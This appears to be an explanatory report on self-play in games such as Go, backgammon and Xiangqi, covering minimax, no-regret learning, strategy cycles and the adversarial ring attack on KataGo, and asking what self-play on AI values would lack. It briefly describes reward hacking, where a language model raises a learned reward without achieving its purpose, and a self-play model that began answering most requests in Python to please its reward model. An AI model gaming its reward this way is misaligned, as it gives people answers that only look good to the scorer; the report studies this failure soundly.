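# Why self-play works in games and what is missing when it is aimed at values

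## What self-play is and what it would mean to aim it at values

Self-play trains an AI system by using copies or earlier versions of itself as opponents, task-setters or judges. It is best known from board games. A program starts with random moves, plays against itself thousands or millions of times, learns from who won, and can end up stronger than any human. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists poker and video games, besides Go and chess, among the areas where self-play has found strategies that surpass human expertise.

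Self-play on values would apply the same method to what a system treats as good or right, and not only to its skill at a task. Developers currently shape a model's values largely through human examples and ratings, which are expensive and contain the raters' mistakes. A Go program learned to outplay people without seeing any human games, so perhaps a model could learn to judge what is good or right better than the people who trained it.

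But Go has three properties that help self-play, and ethics may have none of them. The rules of Go fix the reward. Strength at Go is mostly transitive, meaning that if player A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. Go also has an equilibrium worth finding, which is roughly a way of playing that no opponent can exploit.

### Some terms from game theory

A policy is a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Game theorists call it a strategy. In one position, a Go policy might give a corner move a 60% probability and divide the rest among the other legal moves. When two policies play each other, each player receives a numerical payoff, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss, as in Go and rock-paper-scissors. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, because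 the players can gain or lose together. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, two prisoners who both confess serve seven years each, while two who both lie serve two years each.

A best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent. Against someone who always throws rock, it is paper. A mixed strategy chooses among options at random with fixed probabilities, for example a third each for rock, paper and scissors. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone:

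u_i(π_i\*, π_−i\*) ≥ u_i(π_i, π_−i\*) for every player i and every alternative policy π_i

Here u_i is player i's payoff, the starred policies are the equilibrium ones, and −i means every player except i. Two people who each throw rock, paper and scissors a third of the time are in equilibrium, because the average result stays at zero whatever one of them switches to. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy also guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent, by the minimax theorem. Equilibrium guarantees less in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the equilibrium is for both prisoners to confess and serve seven years.

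### From TD-Gammon to AlphaGo Zero

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the forerunner, a backgammon program in which a neural network chose the moves for both sides, estimated who would win, and corrected its estimates from the result. At first both sides played randomly, and a game could last several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. After 200,000 games, a network that began with no knowledge of good play was about as strong as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. A later version that also used some hand-designed inputs lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

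Robertie thought that a few of the program's strategies improved on the way top humans played. Tesauro also pointed out that backgammon experts had, within twenty years, abandoned beliefs they once held almost unanimously. A program that learns from results can avoid the errors it would inherit by imitating experts. This is probably self-play's main appeal to anyone who suspects that present-day moral opinion contains errors, although in backgammon the players could find out who was wrong by finishing the game.

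DeepMind gave the clearest demonstration of self-play in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero. Its earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, had started by imitating human experts, but AlphaGo Zero started from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program's single neural network, which takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move, and a number v that estimates whether the player to move will win. Training repeats the following loop.

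1. In each position the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play into the future, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a new position for the network to evaluate. The search then assigns each move a probability q according to how often it explored that move. These probabilities usually pick out much stronger moves than the network's first guess.
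2. The program picks moves from the search probabilities, for both sides, until the game ends.
3. The rules score the final board. The result z is +1 or −1.
4. The network learns to imitate the search and to predict the result. It does so by reducing the quantity (z − v)² − q·log p + c‖θ‖². The first term grows when the forecast of the winner was wrong, the second when the network's move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small.
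5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next batch of games, now with a stronger search because the network guiding it is better.

AlphaGo Zero does rely on its own judgement in this loop, because the search constantly uses v, the network's estimate of who is ahead. But z corrects that estimate, and z does not depend on the network's expectations. Silver and colleagues still had to take some care over how z was scored. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean scoring rules that people use are not well defined if a game stops before the borders between territories are settled, so the team used Tromp-Taylor scoring for training and kept the Chinese rules for evaluation matches.

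AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted expert moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within a day.

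Much of the program's strength came from search. On the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the full program reached 5,185, while the network without search reached only 3,055. Search needs the rules as much as scoring does, because the program must know exactly which position follows from each move. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, suggested that similar techniques might next be applied to protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials, which they called "structured problems". In each of these, an experimenter can measure whether the answer worked.

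### How language models learn from human comparisons

No rule can score a language model's answers to most of what people ask it, so developers learn a score from human judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. First, the model learns to imitate answers written by people. Then people compare pairs of the model's answers, which is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and the developers fit a second model to those choices. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

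One of their examples is the question of who the South African president is. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the human rater preferred it. Here the preference has a factual basis, but the method would work the same way without one.

The second model is usually a reward model, which gives each answer a single score r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

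P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

If y scores one point higher than y′, the formula predicts that people will choose y about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. The reward model is typically a language model itself. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that its purpose is to supply rewards without needing a person's judgment each time. Developers can later refine the reward model with new human comparisons of the improved model's answers.

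A reward model is a learned estimate of what people would say, so a language model trained hard against it may learn to exploit its errors instead of giving better answers. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. To limit it, developers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. AlphaGo Zero's training had no such penalty because its starting behaviour was random and there was no reason to stay near it.

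A preference model takes two answers and gives the probability that a person would prefer the first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue for using one in place of a reward model, partly because it can represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which a single score for each answer cannot. In this report, a judge is whoever or whatever decides which answer is better, or whether an answer is acceptable. It may be a human rater, a reward model, a preference model, or a language model told to pick the better answer.

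### The forms that self-play on values could take

Ordinary training on human comparisons is not self-play, because the model has no opponent and the judge is separate from the model. It becomes self-play when copies of the model take over some of the roles, which can be done in several ways.

Answers can compete for a judge's preference. Munos and colleagues built a system in which the current model writes one answer, a blend of the current and original models writes another, and a preference model's comparison of the two provides the reward. They tested it on summarizing text, a task where values hardly come up.

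A model can also grade itself. In *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025) had a model write eight answers to each prompt and score each answer on how well it embodied "Collective Agency", a value the researchers define through knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Other models wrote the prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the model may not be aligned with this value at the start. Their method depends heavily on their assumption that the model has enough common sense to reason about the definition and improve from there.

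In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) combined competition with self-grading on moral dilemmas. They extracted conflicts of duty from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfil both duties at once. The model then wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and compared all 28 pairs, in both orders, for quality of argument. Training made the model more decisive but did not improve its moral judgement on outside tests. The logic program could verify that a dilemma was real, but only the model judged which duty should win.

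In other designs the copies have different jobs. An attacker can try to provoke bad behaviour from a defender, or two debaters can argue opposite sides before a judge. Researchers have trained models in both ways, though mostly for narrower purposes, such as refusing harmful requests or answering questions with known answers. Models have also debated moral questions, at least after their training was finished. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models that changed their verdict sometimes adopted values that only their opponent had invoked at first, but the debate did not train them. The closest example that does involve training is cooperative. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues gave a model and a frozen copy of it opposing personas and up to seven turns to settle a dilemma. An outside model decided whether they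 had agreed and scored the settlement from 0 to 5, and failure to agree earned nothing.

The last form has a model invent its own dilemmas and resolve them. This already exists for computer code. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes programming tasks and solves them. The method depends on an environment that, as *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes it, validates each proposed task and supplies a correct solution. Kuba, Gu and colleagues tried a version for general instructions in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), using a learned reward model to score the answers. One copy of the model wrote requests meant to lower the score, and the other wrote answers meant to raise it. With one of the reward models they tried, the answering copy began responding to most requests in Python, whether or not that was helpful.

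Applying self-play to moral dilemmas is still a proposal. *Moral-Absolute-Zero Reasoner (MAZR)*, an informal online post, describes how it might work. A model would invent a case, such as a doctor who could kill one healthy person to save five patients, and answer it. An answer that broke a fixed rule would score zero. Any other answer would get a score between 0 and 1 from a model trained on existing collections of moral judgements and a written list of principles. The plan keeps most of the coding system but replaces the part that ran the code with this scoring.

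Each part of Go that the training loop relied on would need some counterpart in value learning.

| Part | In Go | In value learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and complete, so the program can work out what follows from any move | What would play the part of the rules, and could a model look ahead with them? |
| Result | The final board determines the winner, whatever the players think | Who or what gives the verdict, and what corrects a wrong one? |
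| Opponent | A copy of the program with exactly opposed interests | Who is the opponent, and does beating it take better values or only better arguments? |
| Strength | Mostly transitive, so one rating predicts most results | If one view wins against a second and the second against a third, does the first win against the third? |
| Solution | An equilibrium policy that no opponent can exploit | If no rival answer can beat an answer before the judge, is that answer good? |

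## Why self-play finds strong strategies in two-player zero-sum games

AlphaGo Zero trained only against itself and then beat programs it had never played. A player that trains this way could learn habits that other opponents would exploit, but two-player zero-sum games always have policies that are safe against every opponent, and a player can find one without playing anyone else.

### The minimax theorem

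Suppose a player has to announce a policy for rock-paper-scissors, and the opponent hears it before choosing a reply. Announcing "always rock" loses every game. Announcing "a third each" costs nothing, because the opponent learns the probabilities but not the next throw. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has policies like this, for which going first is no handicap:

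max_π₁ min_π₂ u(π₁, π₂) = min_π₂ max_π₁ u(π₁, π₂) = v

Here u is player 1's average payoff, so player 2's is −u. On the left, player 1 commits to a policy and player 2 picks the most damaging reply. On the right, player 2 commits first. By the theorem, both orders give the same number v, the value of the game, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors.

Player 1 therefore has a policy that earns at least v on average against anyone, including an opponent who knows the policy in full. Some games favour one side, but that advantage cancels out if the players swap sides. As Schmid shows in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), someone who follows an equilibrium policy as both White and Black cannot lose on average. So a developer doesn't need to know who the program will face.

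The guarantee is purely defensive, though. Throwing a third each also averages zero against someone who always throws rock, whom any child could beat.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this guarantee:

exploitability of π₁ = v − min_π₂ u(π₁, π₂)

"Always rock" has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. A player who throws rock 60% of the time and the others 20% each has an exploitability of 0.4, because an opponent who always throws paper wins 60% of the games and loses 20%. A player who throws each a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. But Schmid points out that a strong chess program with one hidden losing line is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. Exploitability is also hard to compute in large games, so researchers usually have to train a new opponent against the frozen policy and see how much it wins.

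### Why separately trained players need not agree

A game can have more than one equilibrium. Schmid adds a fourth option, water, to rock-paper-scissors, and it draws with everything. Always playing water is then an equilibrium policy, and so is the original policy of playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Two programs trained separately might end up with different policies.

In a two-player zero-sum game, it does no harm if the players' policies come from different equilibria. Player 1's policy earns at least v, the value of the game, and player 2's policy holds player 1 to at most v. Player 1 therefore gets exactly v and neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is also an equilibrium. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík et al., 2021) calls such equilibrium strategies interchangeable. When players share interests, combining policies from different equilibria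 can fail badly. For example, two drivers could collide if one had learned to drive on the left and the other on the right.

### Learning without regret

A computer can find an equilibrium of a small game directly. Schmid writes each player's problem as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, and proves the minimax theorem by showing that the two linear programs must have the same optimum. Go is far too large to solve this way, so a computer has to learn by playing.

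The obvious method is to find the best reply to the opponent's latest policy, let the opponent do the same, and repeat. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts with rock learns to throw paper, then scissors, then rock again, and cycles forever. Every policy in the sequence has an exploitability of 1. But the program spends a third of its time on each, and a player who picked one of the three at random with equal probability before every game could not be exploited.

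Averaging does not always fix a learner that cycles. Schmid warns that rock-paper-scissors is misleading on this point and gives a game where averaging fails. The numbers are the row player's winnings.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 1 | −2 |
| **Row plays B** | −2 | 4 |

In equilibrium, both players choose A two thirds of the time, and the value of the game is zero. But if they keep replying to each other's last move, the row player plays A, B, A, B and the column player plays B, A, B, A, so each plays A only half the time. An opponent who always chose A would win an average of half a point per game against the row player's average policy.

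Along the way, the row player loses 2 points in every single game. Against the same sequence of opposing moves, always choosing B would have won 1 point per game on average. The difference of 3 points per game is the row player's regret. In general, over T games:

regret = max_a Σₜ u(a, π₂ᵗ) − Σₜ u(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ)

The first sum is what the best single option a would have earned against the opponent's actual policies, and the second is what the player earned. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per game shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does.

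Regret matching is a simple example. For each option, the learner keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by always choosing that option. It then chooses options with probabilities proportional to these totals, ignoring the negative ones. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are n options, the regret after T games is at most √(nT). With three options and 10,000 games, the bound is about 173 points, or 0.017 per game. Any no-regret learner must randomize, because an opponent could anticipate a deterministic learner's choices and punish it every time.

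When two no-regret learners play each other, player 1 earns some average payoff r. Because player 1 has little regret, no fixed option would have earned much more than r against player 2's past policies. Playing a fixed option against each of those policies in turn gives the same average payoff as playing it against player 2's average policy, which mixes them equally. So player 1 cannot earn much more than r against that average policy.

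The same reasoning applies to player 2, whose gains are player 1's losses, so no opponent can push player 1's average policy much below r. The two averages are therefore close to an equilibrium, and they get closer as the regrets shrink. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) shows that the amounts the two players could each gain by switching away from their average policies add up to exactly the sum of their regrets per game.

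If the game is symmetric, one learner is enough, because two identical learners with the same starting point would make identical updates. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a single no-regret learner plays against its own current policy, its average policy still approaches equilibrium.

### The average policy and the latest policy

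These results concern the average of all the policies a learner has used. They don't imply that the learner itself ever settles down.

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, shows how a program's average policy can improve while its latest policy does not. Each player gives the best reply to the opponent's average play so far, not to the latest move. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays itself this way, and changes its throw only when another is strictly better, throws rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on in longer and longer runs. After 46 games, an opponent could win 0.13 points per game against the program's average policy. After 9,964 games, this falls to 0.008. But the program is always repeating a single throw, so its latest policy is still as exploitable as a policy can be. The two copies always make the same throw, so every game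 is a draw, and the results don't show that the average policy is improving or that the latest one is exploitable.

Smaller, smoother updates do not solve the problem by themselves. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) ran multiplicative weights, a standard method that gradually raises the probability of options that have earned more. Two players started close to the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, with one throwing rock 40% of the time. After 2,000 steps, that player's rate had fallen to 13.8%, and the pair's distance from equilibrium, by a standard measure of how much probabilities differ, had grown from 0.036 to 1.2. The average policy still converged. A plot of the current policy's win rate against its current opponent would have been flat, because the two policies were rotating together.

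This behaviour is typical of a large family of no-regret methods. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) analysed an idealized, continuous-time version in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*. If some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability, the players circle it and repeatedly return close to their starting point. The latest policies can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which neither player randomizes.

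Other methods do make the latest policy converge. One, extragradient, takes a trial step, finds the direction each player would move from there to do better, and then moves in that direction from the original position. Garrido-Merchán compares it with ordinary gradient steps in a game where each player picks a number, and one player wins the product of the two numbers while the other loses it. The equilibrium is for both players to pick zero. If both start at 1, they are 1.41 from equilibrium. After 200 ordinary steps that distance has grown to 3.83, while after 200 extragradient steps it has shrunk to 0.52.

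Getting the latest policy to converge is harder when players see only their own payoffs. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that its error can shrink no faster than T^(−1/4) in general, where T is the number of games, while the average policy's error can shrink like T^(−1/2). Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many games for the average policy and at least 10,000 times as many for the latest one. In some simple games, as one player gets closer to equilibrium, the other player's choices make less difference, so there is less to learn from. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet fully understand the best attainable speed of convergence, even for simple zero-sum games.

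Developers could use the average instead, but with neural networks that takes some work. One way is to store the old networks and draw one at random before each game. Another is to train a separate network to imitate the learner's past play. Averaging the move probabilities at each position does not generally give the true average, as Schmid shows. Suppose reaching a position takes two particular moves, and one policy makes each of them with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The policies reach the position 64% and 4% of the time, so a true average should reach it 34% of the time. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.5 for each move, and that policy reaches the position only 25% of the time.

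### Why chess and Go are easier still

AlphaGo Zero skipped this averaging and played with its best network so far. This worked partly because Go is a game of perfect information, in which the players move in turn and both see everything. Such a game always has an optimal policy that never randomizes.

The best moves can be worked out backwards from the end of the game. The player with the last move can choose the best result available. One move earlier, the opponent knows what that choice will be and can choose accordingly, and so on back to the first move. At every stage, the best move depends only on what can happen from that position onwards, not on how the players reached it.

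Poker lacks this property. Whether to call a bet depends on which hands the opponent would have bet with, which depends on how the opponent plays in situations that never arose. A player who never bluffs is predictable, so good play has to be partly random.

This is why search is so useful in Go. A program can improve its choice of move in the current position without reconsidering the rest of its policy. A search that reached the end of every line would find the optimal move. AlphaGo Zero's search usually stopped much earlier and relied on the network's estimate of who was ahead, so it was not guaranteed to improve the choice in any one position. But near the end of the game the search could reach actual results, and better estimates there led to better estimates for earlier positions. Schmid and colleagues note that this kind of tree search is not reliable for games with hidden information.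 Their program, which plays poker as well as chess and Go, uses a search based on regret instead.

Even with perfect information, repeatedly replying to the opponent's last strategy can lead to an endless cycle. Schmid gives a small game in which one player's replies include bad moves in positions that the current opponent never reaches. In the next round the opponent plays into those positions, the player fixes the moves there but neglects other positions, and the pattern repeats. The cycle disappears if every reply plays the best move in all positions, including those that nobody currently reaches. The final moves are then correct after the first round, the moves before them after the second, and so on back to the start of the game.

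### The assumptions, and what neural networks do not inherit

The arguments above rest on four assumptions.

- **Two players.** With three or more, there is no longer a single value that every equilibrium guarantees.
- **Exactly opposed interests.** Both the interchangeability of equilibria and the averaging argument depend on one player's gain being the other's loss.
- **A fixed payoff.** Regret compares options by how they would have done in past games, which is a useful guide only if the same two policies would still get the same result today.
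- **Adequate exploration.** The learner needs good estimates for options it seldom chooses, and for positions it seldom reaches but an opponent could steer towards.

Go satisfies the first three completely. A program can only approximate the fourth, since it will never see more than a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

Neural networks also break some of the technical conditions in the proofs, which require that a learner can adjust its policy freely and mix its past policies in any proportion. A network uses the same weights for every position, so an update that improves play in one position can worsen it in another, and there is no general proof that training a network keeps regret low. Schmid and colleagues do prove that their program converges to perfect play as its computation and its capacity to approximate the right answer increase. That is good evidence that the method is sound,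 but it doesn't show how exploitable any particular trained network is.

The gap is clearest in Nim, a children's game with a complete mathematical solution. Players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. When the heap sizes are written in binary, the player to move is losing exactly when each place (ones, twos, fours and so on) has an even number of 1s across the heaps. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the only winning first move is to take the whole heap of nine.

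Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, to play Nim. It did well on very small boards but got worse as they grew. On larger boards, its estimate of who was winning was often no better than a guess. Who is winning in Nim depends on whether certain counts are odd or even, which neural networks have trouble learning. A partly correct count doesn't help, because if one heap is hidden, the others give no clue about who is ahead, whereas half a Go board usually gives some. The search could not improve play using such poor estimates, so the next round of games was no better than the last. The program failed to learn to play well on larger boards even though the minimax theorem fully applies to Nim, which has two players, opposed interests and a fixed payoff.

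## How cycles among strategies defeat self-play

In Nim, self-play stalled because the network could not learn the pattern that decides the game. Self-play can also fail to make a program stronger overall even if it keeps learning to beat its latest version, because the strategies it learns can beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors.

### Ratings, and what self-play assumes about them

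Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, treat a game as a function φ that takes two agents, such as two trained networks, and gives the first one's payoff against the second. The game is zero-sum and both sides have the same options, so swapping the agents only flips the sign:

φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v)

One possible payoff is the probability that v beats w, minus a half. An agent that wins 90% of its games against another then has a payoff of 0.4, and one that wins half has a payoff of zero.

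In a transitive game, as Balduzzi and colleagues define it, every agent has a rating f, and the payoff is the difference between the two ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

This is stricter than the usual meaning of transitive, which requires only that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Here the margins must also add up. In such a game, a change that gains 0.1 against one opponent gains 0.1 against all of them, so a program can train against any single fixed opponent.

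Win rates can't behave quite like this, since nobody wins more than 100% of the time. In a monotonic game the payoff still depends only on the gap between the ratings, but it can level off as the gap grows. The Elo system used in chess and Go is an example:

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(f(v) − f(w))/400))

The choice of opponent does matter here. A player who gains 100 rating points goes from winning 50% of games against a former equal to winning 64%. Against someone 1,200 points weaker, the same gain raises the win rate from 99.90% to 99.94%, which a learner could hardly detect. Self-play avoids this problem because the program plays against its own latest version, which is always about as strong as it is.

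Developers base most reward models on the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Elo formula. They therefore assume that human preferences between answers form a monotonic game.

A round of self-play shows only that the new version beats the old one. For example, each new AlphaGo Zero network had to beat the best network so far, but not the ones before it. In a monotonic game, each win means a higher rating, so version 50 also beats versions 1 to 48. If no such rating exists, version 50 might beat version 49 but lose to version 10.

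### A game where every improvement leads back to the start

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if every agent's average payoff against all agents is zero. Any wins against some opponents come with equal losses against others, so no agent is better than another overall.

Their example is the disc game. Each agent is a point (v₁, v₂) in a disc, and its payoff against another agent is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

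Suppose the disc has a radius of 1 and a program starts at (1, 0). The best response is (0, −1), which wins by 0×0 − (−1)×1 = 1. The best response to (0, −1) is (−1, 0), and the best response to (−1, 0) is (0, 1). Both also win by 1, the largest margin the game allows. The program has now beaten its previous strategy three times in a row, but its original strategy, (1, 0), beats (0, 1) by 1.

Taking small steps does not help. The only safe agent is at the centre, (0, 0), where it draws with everyone. Suppose a program starts 0.1 from the centre. In each round it moves a tenth of its distance from the centre, in the direction that gains most against its current version. That direction is always at right angles to the line from the centre, so the program circles and slowly drifts outwards. After a full turn, each version beats the 31 before it and loses to the 32 before those. After 463 rounds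 the program reaches the edge of the disc, where the right opponent can beat it by 1, up from 0.1 at the start. A developer who tested each version against the previous 20 would have seen steady progress throughout.

Colonel Blotto is a more natural game with the same problem. In the version Balduzzi and colleagues used, two players each divide 10 coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Dividing the coins 5–5–0 beats 4–3–3, which beats 6–2–2, which beats 5–5–0. With the same amount of training, self-play's final agent did worse than the collections of agents produced by three other methods, all of which trained against a growing collection of agents. When the researchers kept every agent self-play had produced, not only the last, self-play slightly outperformed two of the three, so it had produced useful strategies earlier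 in training and then replaced them.

### Splitting a game into ratings and cycles

Most games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one, and their proof shows how to find the two parts.

1. Give each agent a rating equal to its average payoff against all agents, including the zero it gets against itself.
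2. For each pair of agents, subtract the difference between their ratings from the payoff.
3. Whatever is left is cyclic. Ratings average zero across all agents, because every win is someone else's loss. An agent's rating differences therefore average out to its own rating, which is also its average payoff, so subtracting them leaves an average of zero.

Suppose that, among three agents, a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 90% of the time, and c beats a 60% of the time. Measured as win rates above 50%, these margins are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1.

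| Payoff of row against column | a | b | c | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| **b** | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **c** | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |

Based on the ratings alone, a should beat b by 0.1, b should beat c by 0.1, and a should beat c by 0.2. Subtracting these margins from the actual ones leaves a pure cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by 0.3. The ratings rank a above c, even though c beats a in actual play. A program that started as c and kept switching to the best response would become b, then a, then c again.

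Agent c beats a because the cyclic part, 0.3, is larger than the 0.2 gap between their ratings. If the gap were 0.4 and the cyclic part stayed the same, a would beat c by 0.1, and self-play would climb from c to b to a and stop. So a game can have a large cyclic part without trapping self-play, as long as the rating gaps are large enough to outweigh it.

The ratings also depend on which agents are in the population. Adding a second copy of c lowers a's rating to 0.05 and raises b's to 0.1. Now b ranks first, although no result between any two agents has changed.

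The decomposition can find a cyclic part even when no agents beat each other in a circle. Suppose a beats b 88% of the time, b beats c 88% of the time, and a beats c 98% of the time, which is what Elo predicts for equally spaced ratings. The ranking is consistent, but the decomposition still leaves a cyclic part of about 0.09, because a's margin over c is smaller than the other two margins added together. Balduzzi and colleagues also suggest using the logarithm of the odds of winning as the payoff, which makes the cyclic part disappear in this case.

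### Cycles in Xiangqi

Cycles are easy to construct in games where players choose at the same time. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, looked for them in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where players take turns and see the whole board. They trained a program by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and matched three of its successive versions against each other, with at least 100 games per pair. One version beat another 62% of the time, the second beat the third 54% of the time, and the third beat the first 63% of the time. (The paper's text has the second version beating the first in the last pairing, which contradicts the 62% and is presumably a misprint.)

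Applying the decomposition to these figures gives a cycle of about 0.10, while the largest gap between ratings is 0.06. The 54% is weak evidence, though. If that pair played only 100 games, two equally strong players could easily have produced the same result, and if the two are equally strong, there is no cycle.

Li and colleagues also analysed more than 10,000 games between people on a website. They grouped players by Elo rating, compared each group's results against every other, and counted the cycles in which group A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. These cycles were most common at middling ratings and became rarer towards the top and bottom, a pattern that other researchers had predicted and compared to a spinning top. Some of the cycles may be noise, since groups of similar strength score close to 50% against each other, and a few lucky games can reverse the apparent winner.

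### How a weak player beats KataGo

The most striking cycle is in Go. KataGo is an open-source program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and it is far stronger than any human in normal play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match where he received a two-stone handicap (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

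Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their attacker started from random play and faced a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to later ones as the attacker improved, and then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo could do.

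The first attack won almost on a technicality, by tricking KataGo into passing too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which KataGo had trained with. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing when that could change the result, and the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

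Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a much deeper weakness. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a large ring, then quietly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. They call this the cyclic attack because of the ring's shape, but it is called the "ring attack" below to avoid confusion with cycles among strategies.

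The ring attack won every game when KataGo played without search. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the attacker still won 97.3% of games, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. At 10 million simulations, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker is nevertheless a bad Go player. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. If the last two results are close to certain, the decomposition gives a cycle of 0.49 out of a possible 0.5 and ratings within 0.02 of each other. A self-play program that only met opponents like itself would get no evidence from its games that such an attacker existed.

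KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of a typical game that it loses this way. The estimate often drops only one move before the ring is captured. The researchers could find the weakness only because the final score decided who had won. If KataGo's estimate had decided it, nearly every position on the way to these defeats would have counted as a success. A model that grades a copy of itself on moral judgements will likewise count mistakes as successes if the two share a blind spot.

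People can exploit the weakness too, and other Go programs share it. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring attack from game records and, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have since used the ring attack to beat several more.

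### Why self-play missed it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered one explanation in a comment on the online post *Go has been un-solved*. To tell whether a group of stones is in danger, a network has to count the group's liberties, the empty points next to it. Wu thought that KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, had learned a simple way of counting that works more than 99.9% of the time. It presumably fails on a ring because the information can travel all the way round and return to where it started. Rings were so rare in training that these failures did little to push the network towards a better method. Wu was over 70% confident in this general explanation.

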